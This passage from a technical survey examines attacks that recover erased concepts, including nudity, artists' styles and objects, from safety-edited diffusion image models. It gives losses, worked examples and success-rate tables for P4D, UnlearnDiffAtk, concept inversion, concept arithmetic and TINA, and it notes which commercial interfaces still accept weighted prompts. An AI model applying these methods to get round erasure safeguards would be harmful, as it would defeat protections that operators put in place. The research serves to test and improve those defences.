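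$$\log p(z \mid c) \approx C - E(c), \qquad E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every label and cancels:

$$p(c_i \mid z) \approx \frac{e^{-E(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{E(c_i) - E(c_j)}}$$

The classifier depends only on the differences between the labels' errors. This makes it practical, because the error for one label varies widely with the noise drawn, but the difference between two labels' errors varies much less when both use the same noise. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) applies the same rule to Stable Diffusion 2 with 50 timesteps.

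To turn the classifier into an attack, let $z$ be the latent of a zebra picture and let the attacker's prompt be one of the labels, with embedding $c' = \tau(x')$. The errors of the other labels don't depend on $x'$, so they can go into a single positive constant $K$:

$$p(c' \mid z) \approx \frac{1}{1 + K e^{E(c')}}, \qquad K = \sum_{c_j \ne c'} e^{-E(c_j)}$$

This probability rises whenever $E(c')$ falls. The attacker therefore only has to solve

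$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(x')) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

The loss no longer contains the other labels, so the attacker doesn't have to choose any. Zhang and colleagues reach the same loss through an upper bound and show that it is exact for two labels, and the version with $K$ extends this to any fixed set of labels.

Suppose the only labels are "a zebra" and "a horse", and the original model's errors for them are 10.2 and 11.2. The probability of "a zebra" is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If erasure raises the error for "a zebra" to 12.2, the probability falls to 27%. The attacker looks for tokens that bring the error back down to about 10.2.

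The attack uses the same loss as training but adjusts the prompt instead of the weights. Each term in the average needs only one denoiser pass, so the attack can compute that term's gradient and free the memory before starting the next.

A prompt with a low loss may still fail to produce a zebra. The noisy latents used in the search are made from a picture of a zebra and, except at the noisiest steps, contain traces of it, whereas sampling starts from pure noise. So the attacker has to generate an image to find out whether the prompt works.

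### Results for UnlearnDiffAtk

UnlearnDiffAtk adds three tokens before a prompt for an erased object or style, and five before one for nudity, violence or illegal activity. Its search samples 50 timesteps and makes 40 updates. Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's original seed and guidance scale and ran P4D on the same prompts. They used 50 prompts for each object, 50 for Van Gogh's style and 142 for nudity. All the protected models come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

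| Erased concept | Protected model | No attack (%) | P4D (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | ESD | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Parachute | ESD | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| Tench (a fish) | ESD | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Tench | Forget-Me-Not | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 16 | 78 | 76 |
| Nudity | ESD | 20.42 | 69.71 | 76.05 |
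| Nudity | SLD, maximum | 33.10 | 77.46 | 82.39 |

The success rates include prompts that already worked without the attack. For Van Gogh's style, an image counted as a success if a classifier ranked that style in its top three out of 129. When the style had to rank first, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was only 32%, compared with 2% without an attack.

UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage over P4D is mostly speed. On one graphics processor, an attack on an object took 31 minutes on average, compared with 44 for P4D. The attacker also needs only a picture of the erased concept. When Zhang and colleagues made the target pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4, the success rate for nudity fell only from 76.05% to 73.94%, and the rate for churches stayed at 60%. They also show examples where pictures from the internet worked.

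Another test measured how much the gradient contributes by replacing UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised tokens with random ones. It allowed 40 attempts, the same as the number of updates. For nudity in ESD, the random tokens succeeded with 57.75% of prompts. Trying random text therefore accounts for about 37 of the 56 percentage points that UnlearnDiffAtk gained over the original prompts.

### Concept inversion

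P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both end with text that anyone can type. Concept inversion, the attack in Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, drops that requirement. It adds a made-up word to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns the vector $v$ that represents it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this vector has 768 numbers, which can take any values, whereas a real token must use one of the vectors already in the vocabulary. If $x_v$ is a sentence such as "a photo of" followed by the new word, the search solves

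$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(x_v)) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

This attack uses UnlearnDiffAtk's loss but optimizes a free vector instead of tokens. The method comes from textual inversion, which people use to teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photos.

Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures, but is not allowed to change the model. They used 6 pictures for a style, 30 for an object and 25 for a person. The search took 1,000 updates, or 5,000 for a person, on one graphics processor.

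They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object, making 500 images of each. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object when the prompt used its ordinary name and when it used the learned word. Without erasure, the classifier recognised the object in 77.9% of images on average across all ten kinds, and in 93.6% for one of them, the English springer, a breed of dog.

| Erasure method | Ten objects: name (%) | Ten objects: learned word (%) | Springer: name (%) | Springer: learned word (%) |
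|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.2 | 48.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Negative prompts | 28.6 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 90.4 |
| SLD, medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 24.6 | 96.4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

For two erased celebrities, the average recognition rate rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. Fifty people also rated, on a five-point scale, how well images matched an erased artist's style, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

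The attack failed to recover springer spaniels or churches from models edited with Forget-Me-Not, so Pham and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it can fully circumvent all seven erasure methods. They explain that models that resist the attack can also draw unrelated subjects badly. Such a model may be unable to draw a springer because the edit damaged its image generation in general.

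The basic loss failed against negative prompts and SLD, because it ignores the way they change the guidance formula. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in that formula with the forbidden concept, whose embedding is $c_f$. Pham and colleagues therefore look for a word that makes the protected prediction equal the one that ordinary guidance would give for the concept:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_f) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(x_v)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_f)\big] \;=\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_f) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

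In the earlier guidance example, the denoiser predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 for "zebra", so ordinary guidance at $s = 7.5$ gives 0.95. With "zebra" as the negative prompt, prompting with "zebra" gives only 0.3 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.3. To get back to 0.95, the new word must lead to a prediction of about 0.387, which is further from 0.2 than the prediction for "zebra", so the attack has to overshoot the concept, much as Ring-A-Bell does.

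SLD is harder to attack because its correction at each step depends on earlier steps. Pham and colleagues approximate it by running through 35 evenly spaced timesteps, so this version comes closer to a full sampling run. SLD's maximum setting was the hardest to circumvent, but it can change an image completely.

### Erasure as an input filter

Pham and colleagues suspected that all seven methods mainly block certain inputs and leave the concept in the model. The recovered images support this, since the attack changed no weights. But a vector learned from pictures of springers also contains information about springers, so it might have supplied what erasure had removed from the model.

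Two experiments tested whether textual inversion can supply a concept the model lacks. The first used four film characters on ordinary Stable Diffusion. Inversion worked much better for the two who appeared often in a large public collection of training images than for the two who appeared rarely or not at all. The second used two small models trained on handwritten digits, one of them without the digit 0. Inversion reproduced the 0 less well in that model. The digit test is more convincing because the two models differed only in their training data. Both tests suggest that a word found by inversion mostly draws on what the model learned in training, though they don't rule out that it adds some detail.

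Pham and colleagues also took words learned from models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased and used them in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they produced his style again. If the words had relied only on peculiarities of the edited weights, they should have failed there. Apparently, erasure mainly broke the link between the name "Van Gogh" and the style, which the learned words can still produce in both versions.

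Comparing the five methods that change weights to an input filter is only an analogy, and newer methods differ in how much of a concept they remove. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on several newer methods after the tench had been erased. Against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk had a success rate of 2.0%, but concept inversion succeeded with 95.2% of images. A model that resists optimised text can therefore still contain nearly everything needed to draw the concept. Concept inversion's success rate was much lower against two methods that train against learned words, at 3.6% for STEREO and 0.4% for ReCARE, which the paper introduces.

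Optimised text can still be stronger than a free vector. For Van Gogh's style in UCE, the text succeeded 76.0% of the time and the learned word 61.8%. The text attack keeps the painter's name in the prompt, which may help where erasure is incomplete.

### How well the results transfer

An attack fitted to one model may not work on another. Chin and colleagues tested the prompts that P4D had found for each protected model on the others. Of the 16-token prompts that worked on ESD, 94.90% also worked on SLD's maximum setting and 62.24% on the model with negative prompts, but only 17.78% of the prompts for SLD's maximum setting worked on ESD. One likely reason is that the search for SLD ran with the protection off, so it did not favour prompts that still work when the weights change. Some of the original prompts may also have worked on SLD already, since the team had screened each set only against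 the model under attack.

The prompts depended little on the seed. When each was run with ten new seeds, prompts for ESD succeeded 7.4 times on average, and prompts for SLD's maximum setting succeeded 9.6 times.

In early 2024, Chin and colleagues also tried prompts on models whose weights the search had not used, choosing only prompts that had worked on all four protected models. The success rates were 56.14% on Stable Diffusion XL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. The paper gives no rates for ordinary prompts on these systems, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. Midjourney and OpenAI have since released newer models.

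The transfer results for UnlearnDiffAtk show why an attack's success rate should be compared with the rate without an attack. Its prompts for ESD succeeded 81.69% of the time on a Forget-Me-Not version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the original prompts had succeeded 88.03% of the time on the same kind of model with no attack. On Forget-Me-Not versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the transferred prompts succeeded 39.44% and 49.30% of the time.

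A learned word is harder to transfer to another model than a prompt. The learned vector worked in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 because the text encoder was the same, but it would be meaningless in Stable Diffusion 2, which has a different encoder.

### Benefits and costs of the gradient

| Attack | What the search changes | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Tokens | Protected model, unprotected model | Text |
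| UnlearnDiffAtk | Tokens | Protected model, one target picture | Text |
| Concept inversion | A word vector | Protected model, several pictures | A vector |

The main benefit of using the weights is a faster search that can account for the particular erasure. Chin and colleagues compared P4D with Advprompt, a 2023 search method that doesn't use gradients. P4D took 20 to 30 minutes per prompt, and Advprompt took 3 to 5 hours. For cars, P4D succeeded with all ten prompts and Advprompt with five. For nudity in ESD, P4D succeeded with nine and Advprompt with one. Against negative prompts, Advprompt succeeded with four and P4D with three, but ten prompts per test are too few for such a small difference to mean much.

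P4D's speed also required two graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, to hold both models, whereas Ring-A-Bell needs only the text encoder.

None of the three attacks includes a prompt filter in its loss, and the experiments on protected models ran without one. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that P4D's prompts are often incoherent and contain sensitive words related to the target. A simple list of forbidden words can block such a prompt even when the prompt defeats concept erasure.

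## What happens when the attacker changes the sampling process?

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search for new text, and concept inversion searches for a new word vector. All three then sample the image as usual, with one embedding and random starting noise. An attacker who controls the sampler can change those settings instead. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) puts several attacks of this kind in a separate class, including concept arithmetic, which combines several prompts in one image, and TINA, which uses no text and computes the starting noise from a picture.

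### Adding and subtracting prompts

The guidance for a prompt with embedding $c$ is the scaled difference that the prompt makes to the predicted noise:

$$g(c) = s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

A system that accepts several prompts adds up their guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \sum_j d_j\, g(c_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is +1 for a prompt the image should follow and −1 for one it should avoid. Petsiuk and Saenko call this compositional inference. In earlier work they cite, adding the guidance for "fast" to a picture of a car produced a sports car, and subtracting it produced a bulkier car.

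Guidance therefore seems to add up roughly as meanings do, at least for some concepts. If $g^*$ is the guidance in the original model, $c_t$ the target concept and $c_d$ an unrelated "detour" concept, then

$$g^*(c_t + c_d) \approx g^*(c_t) + g^*(c_d)$$

If the target is "zebra" and the detour is "cake", the combined prompt could be "a cake in the shape of a zebra". Subtracting the guidance for "a cake" should leave the guidance for a zebra. An attacker could simply ask an unprotected model for a zebra, but in a model with zebras erased, the detour could help recover them, provided the erasure affected the word "zebra" more than the two cake prompts.

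Petsiuk and Saenko assume exactly this. They write the guidance of the protected model as a mixture,

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + \big(1-\lambda(c)\big)\,g^*(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = e^{-|c - c_t|/\sigma^2}$$

where $y_0$ is whatever the erasure put in the concept's place, such as the guidance for "horse". The degree of erasure, $\lambda$, is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Their reason is that the training loss of most erasure methods mentions only the target and perhaps a few neighbours, so nothing forces the model to change elsewhere. The formula is an idealisation, because a real edit won't usually move all 16,384 numbers of a guidance vector in a straight line towards $y_0$.

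Under this assumption, the subtraction gives

$$g(c_t + c_d) - g(c_d) = \big[\lambda(c_t + c_d) - \lambda(c_d)\big]\,y_0 + \big[1-\lambda(c_t + c_d)\big]\,g^*(c_t + c_d) - \big[1-\lambda(c_d)\big]\,g^*(c_d)$$

If both prompts are far enough from "zebra", both values of $\lambda$ are close to 0. The first term then disappears, leaving $g^*(c_t + c_d) - g^*(c_d)$, which is roughly $g^*(c_t)$, the guidance that the erasure was meant to remove.

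The detour concept must be far from "zebra" but still combine with it in a phrase the model can interpret. Petsiuk and Saenko chose "a cake in the shape of a zebra" over "a cake and a zebra" because they expected it to lie closer to "cake", and so further from the erased concept.

### The zebra and the cake in numbers

In this invented example, each guidance vector has three numbers, for zebra, cake and horse, and the erasure has replaced zebras with horses.

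| Prompt | Original guidance | Degree of erasure | Guidance after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a zebra | (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) |
| a cake in the shape of a zebra | (1, 1, 0) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) |
| a cake | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

Subtracting the last vector from the one above it gives (0.8, −0.2, 0.2). The attacker adds this to the guidance for the original prompt and gets (0.9, −0.2, 1.1). The zebra number has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, but the horse number is still slightly higher, at 1.1.

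A second and third detour would help. Petsiuk and Saenko also use text that spells out the target's name, minus plain "text", and a song about the target, minus "a song". If each detour contributes as much as the cake did, the zebra number reaches 2.5 and the horse number only 1.5.

Another version needs no detour. If the erasure replaced the target with an anchor concept $c_a$ and left the anchor itself alone, then

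$$g(c_t) - g(c_a) = \big(1 - \lambda(c_t)\big)\big[g^*(c_t) - g^*(c_a)\big]$$

Subtracting "horse" from "zebra" therefore points in the right direction unless the erasure is complete, but the difference shrinks as $\lambda(c_t)$ approaches 1. At 0.5 the difference is (0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the protected model's (0.5, 0, 0.5) restores the original (1, 0, 0). At 0.9 it is (0.1, 0, −0.1). The method fails if the anchor includes the target, since subtracting "robot" also subtracts R2-D2. Petsiuk and Saenko advise defenders to choose such broad anchors.

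### Gains by erasure method

Petsiuk and Saenko tested 15 objects and characters on protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 20 prompts for each and five seeds per prompt. They counted an image as a success if its CLIP score for the concept exceeded a chosen percentile of the original model's scores. At the 50th percentile, the original model succeeds half the time by definition. They plotted the success rates but did not list them.

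| Erasure method | Effect of the attacks | Side effects of the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation, 100 training steps | Overcame much of the erasure | – |
| Concept Ablation, 200 steps | Still worked, but less well | Fewest of the three methods |
| ESD-u | Raised a low success rate many times over | Less detail, and often no C-3PO after the erasure of R2-D2 |
| UCE | Raised a low success rate many times over | Less variety, with gold textures behind most pictures of C-3PO |

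The more resistant models had also lost more of their ability to generate other things, as one would expect if resistance requires changes far from the target.

The attacks raised the number of nudity detections in models protected by ESD-u, UCE and Selective Amnesia, sometimes above the number for the original model. Restoring the lost guidance can't alone explain those higher numbers, so the extra prompts must also have pushed harder towards the concept than an ordinary prompt does. The comparison used ordinary sampling for the original model, so it doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

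Ring-A-Bell and P4D look for odd inputs near the erased concept that the erasure missed. Concept arithmetic doesn't rely on such inputs, so training a model to resist them wouldn't stop it. Petsiuk and Saenko argue that a defence would have to change the model's output for all concepts. A prompt filter is a simpler defence, because the attack's prompts name the target openly and a word list would catch them.

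### Who still offers the interface

Concept arithmetic requires an interface that accepts several prompts with positive and negative weights, but it doesn't require optimisation or access to the model's weights. In 2024, Petsiuk and Saenko cited Midjourney and Stability AI as two companies that sold such an interface.

Both have since moved away from it, though neither has withdrawn it completely. The *Version* page of Midjourney's documentation shows multi-prompts as available in V6 but not in V7, which became the default in June 2025. Customers can still use them, but only by selecting version 6.1 or earlier. Midjourney also requires the weights to add up to a positive number, which limits how much a customer can subtract.

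Stability AI's *Stability.ai REST API (v1)* still describes a list of prompts, each with its own weight. But according to Stability AI's *StabilityAI REST API*, the company has been building a newer interface as its main one since March 2024 and adds no new features to the old one. AWS's *Stable Image Ultra request and response* describes a prompt and a negative prompt for a more recent Stability model on Amazon's cloud. A negative prompt also subtracts guidance, so this change restricts concept arithmetic but doesn't rule it out in principle.

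An interface alone doesn't make a service vulnerable. Petsiuk and Saenko ran their experiments on open models with known erasure methods. If a service relies on filters instead of erasure, the attacker may have no erased direction to restore.

### Running the sampler backwards

TINA starts from a picture of the erased concept and looks for the starting noise from which the protected model would produce it. This is possible because some samplers are deterministic, meaning they add no randomness after the start, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image.

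The best-known deterministic sampler is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). Let $\bar\alpha_t$ measure how much of the image is left at step $t$, falling from 1 for a clean latent to nearly 0 at step $T$. The sampler first uses the predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, to estimate the clean latent, then mixes that estimate with slightly less of the same noise:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(z_t - \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big), \qquad z_{t-1} = \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + \hat z_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

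Solving for $z_t$ gives the step in the other direction, from image towards noise:

$$z_t = A_t\, z_{t-1} + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c), \qquad A_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}, \qquad B_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - A_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides of the equation, so ordinary DDIM inversion uses the noise predicted for $z_{t-1}$ in place of the noise predicted for $z_t$. The two are usually similar.

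Suppose the latent is a single number, with $z_{t-1} = 1$, $A_t = 0.9$ and $B_t = 0.3$, and the denoiser always predicts noise equal to its input. Ordinary inversion estimates $z_t$ as 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2. Sampling from 1.2 gives (1.2 − 0.3 × 1.2) / 0.9, or about 0.93, instead of the original 1. The exact value of $z_t$ solves $z_t = 0.9 + 0.3 z_t$ and is about 1.286. A 7% error may be harmless at one step, but errors can accumulate over the 50 steps of a typical inversion.

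*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which ordinary inversion fails on an erased model. If the attacker uses the concept's name as the prompt, the model counteracts it. If the prompt is empty, the text-based defence has little to act on, but errors build up, and the result keeps the picture's layout but loses details such as brushwork.

TINA keeps the empty prompt and corrects each step. It begins with the ordinary estimate of $z_t$ and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce

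$$\mathcal{L}_t(z_t) = \big\lVert A_t\, z_{t-1} + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) - z_t \big\rVert_2^2$$

This loss is zero when $z_t$ satisfies the exact equation. TINA makes 25 adjustments at each of 50 steps, then samples from the same protected model, starting from the final latent and using an empty prompt. Guidance has no effect because, with an empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions are identical.

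The attacker needs white-box access to the weights to calculate these gradients and find TINA's starting latent. The attacker also needs enough control of the sampler to set every number in that latent. Few customers of a commercial service have either.

### Results for TINA and TINA+

Xiang and colleagues made their target pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their ablation used a model from which ESD had erased the tench. Ordinary inversion with a text prompt succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 46% for TINA with too few adjustments and 70% for full TINA.

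In August 2026 the same group published an extended version, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows success rates for both. SalUn and Scissorhands are general unlearning methods that researchers have adapted to image generators.

| Erased concept | Protected model | TINA (%) | TINA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 82.39 | 86.44 |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 78.87 | 92.37 |
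| Nudity | SalUn | 71.13 | 73.73 |
| Nudity | STEREO | 80.99 | 97.46 |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Van Gogh's style | AdvUnlearn | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Tench | ESD | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Tench | SalUn | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Tench | Scissorhands | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Tench | STEREO | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Judging by their percentages for nudity, the two papers appear to have used different numbers of pictures, so small differences between those results mean little. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. After ESD had erased parachutes, ordinary prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ succeeded with 42 of 50 target pictures.

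STEREO resisted best on Van Gogh's style. In the failed attacks that Xiang and colleagues show, TINA restored the composition but not the brushwork or colours. They suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style as well as its link to the text.

AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, so an attack with an empty prompt runs on what is essentially the original denoiser. TINA's 70.0% success rate against AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh's style is therefore probably close to what it would achieve with no erasure. TINA also achieved 70.0% against ESD, which does change the denoiser. Either ESD left the knowledge of the style intact, or the test doesn't measure that knowledge.

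### Does the noise carry the picture?

Xiang and colleagues concluded from TINA that erasure methods cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes avoiding a concept from destroying it, and probes for the concept with added noise, inpainting and half-finished images.

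But TINA gives the model far more than a hint. The starting latent has as many numbers as the latent of the finished picture, and the attacker calculates it from that picture. An extreme case shows what can go wrong. If a broken denoiser always predicts zero noise, the inversion formula becomes $z_t = A_t z_{t-1}$, and after all the steps

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\; z_0$$

The "noise" is then a faint copy of the picture, with a tenth of the original's strength if $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.01. Sampling scales it back up and returns a perfect zebra, even if the model has learned nothing.

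Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had already given reason for doubt in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They inverted pictures of six erased concepts in models protected by up to nine methods. They used a more accurate inversion procedure, with captions, and measured how closely each reconstruction matched its picture. For the tench, the average match was 31.41 decibels in the original model and in every erased one. A classifier recognised the fish in 78% of the reconstructions from the ESD model, the same share as from the original.

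Rusanovsky and colleagues took this as evidence that the models still remembered the concepts. The near-identical figures fit the other explanation equally well. They are also in some tension with the claim that erasure blocks inversion with text, and suggest that much of the trouble with ordinary inversion comes from its inaccuracy.

They had a safeguard against artificial solutions, which was to check that the recovered latents were plausible as random noise. For noise with $D$ independent standard normal numbers, however, the negative log-likelihood is

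$$-\log p(z_T) = \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2$$

The score depends only on the size of the latent, not on any pattern inside it. Rusanovsky and colleagues note that a latent of all zeros has the best possible score but produces a poor image, so they compare scores with those of ordinary noise and harmless images.

They also cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled picture and put the patches of the result back in order. The CLIP score for "church" fell by only 10%, though a classifier's score dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had presumably never learned to generate scrambled churches, so the latent must have carried at least part of that picture. The reconstruction was much worse than the intact church's, which suggests that what the model has learned about ordinary images also matters.

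*M-ErasureBench* (2025) states that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". It also tests a version of the attack in which an unprotected surrogate model performs the inversion and the erased model only does the sampling. This version is easier to prepare, but its results are harder to interpret because the concept has not been erased from the surrogate.

The original TINA paper offers one reply. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the recovered noise for four objects, the points did not group by object, but the denoiser's internal activations did. They took this to mean that the noise had activated knowledge stored in the model. But a two-dimensional plot can miss a pattern that the denoiser detects, and the activations would probably group by object too if the noise itself carried a picture of a church or a fish.

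### The untrained network

In the TINA+ paper, Xiang and colleagues ran a much better control. They replaced the denoiser with a randomly weighted network that had learned nothing about images, so any success at recovering a picture had to be false. They then tried to recover 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style, untrained network (%) | Taylor Swift, untrained network (%) |
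|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48.0 | 86.0 |
| TINA | 60.0 | 88.0 |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| TINA+ | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TINA "recovered" Van Gogh's style from an untrained network 60% of the time, compared with 70% from the ESD model and 44% from the STEREO model. The original success rates are therefore not good evidence that the erased models retained the style.

TINA+ makes two changes to prevent this. It skips the first tenth of the inversion by adding random noise to the picture's latent directly, the "noisy start" in the table. It also penalises latents that are too small. If a clean latent $z_0$ with $D$ numbers receives the proper amount of noise for step $t$, its squared size has the mean and variance

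$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D, \qquad v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big(m_t + \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2\big)$$

TINA+ adds a penalty when the actual squared size falls more than ten standard deviations below this mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \max\!\big(0,\; -r_t - 10\big)^2, \qquad r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $D$ is 16,384. Suppose the picture's latent has a squared size of 12,000 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. The expected squared size is 14,192, with a standard deviation of about 142. The faint copy from the broken denoiser would have a squared size of 6,000, nearly 58 standard deviations below that. Xiang and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in the untrained network, while latents in the original Stable Diffusion stayed close to the expected size.

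The control shows that TINA+ blocks this false result, so its results of 46% to 74% for Van Gogh's style across eight protected models are better evidence than TINA's figures. The latent could still carry the picture in other ways, because the penalty checks only a single number at each step. For example, a zebra picture scaled up to the size of ordinary noise would pass.

An untrained network is also easy to exclude, because it can't denoise anything. An erased model has learned a lot about fur, grass, horses and striped cloth, so it might assemble a zebra from a detailed latent even if it retained nothing specific to zebras.

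Concept arithmetic avoids this difficulty. The attacker supplies only text and gets a new picture, so the zebra's appearance must come from the model. TINA returns a picture the attacker already had, so it is more useful for testing a model than for obtaining forbidden images.

Neither TINA paper includes a control model trained on ordinary pictures but never on the concept. Pham and colleagues ran a small test of this kind for concept inversion, using a digit model that had never seen a 0. If TINA+ could reproduce a zebra picture as often from a model trained without zebras as from an erased one, its success would not be evidence of what erasure had left behind. If it succeeded only on the erased model, that would strongly support the claim that visual knowledge survives erasure.

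## Which kind of attack recovers more from the same protected model?

Most results so far are a poor guide to which attack is stronger, because they come from each attack's inventors, who chose the models, concepts and classifier themselves. Since 2025, several studies have run different kinds of attack on the same protected models.

### Seven erasure methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues ran the widest range of tests. They erased ten objects, such as churches, golf balls and springer spaniels, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one concept at a time. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, they used four other methods. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit, each time looking for embeddings that still bring the concept back. STEREO finds learned words that revive the concept and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that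 the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, which changes the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^+$. It then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta = \theta^* - \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^*), \qquad \alpha = 1.75$$

Two of the probes search for an input. UnlearnDiffAtk optimises a few tokens of text, and concept inversion learns a free word vector, here from 100 pictures. The other three do not change the prompt. One adds fresh noise after every denoising step. Another uses inpainting, covering the middle of a picture of the concept and having the erased model fill the gap. In the last, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the image.

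The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier's first choice was the erased object. The last column gives the same rate for objects the method was not supposed to affect. The percentages exclude the three styles.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned word | Added noise | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
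| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |

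Excluding inpainting, the learned word recovered the most from the models that were easiest to attack. With UCE, the object appeared in 4.4% of images for plain prompts, 26.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised text and 71.2% for the learned word. The learned word also beat the optimised text on five of the seven models. The comparison was uneven because the word was trained with 3,000 updates and 100 pictures, while the text was optimised with 40 updates.

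RECE shows that a model can look robust when tested only with text and still be vulnerable to other attacks. It held UnlearnDiffAtk to 7.2%, about as well as gradient ascent did, and did far less damage to other objects, but the learned word still brought the object back in 58.2% of images.

The noise probe changes the ordinary sampling step to

$$z_{t-1} = (z_t - \alpha\,\hat\epsilon) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

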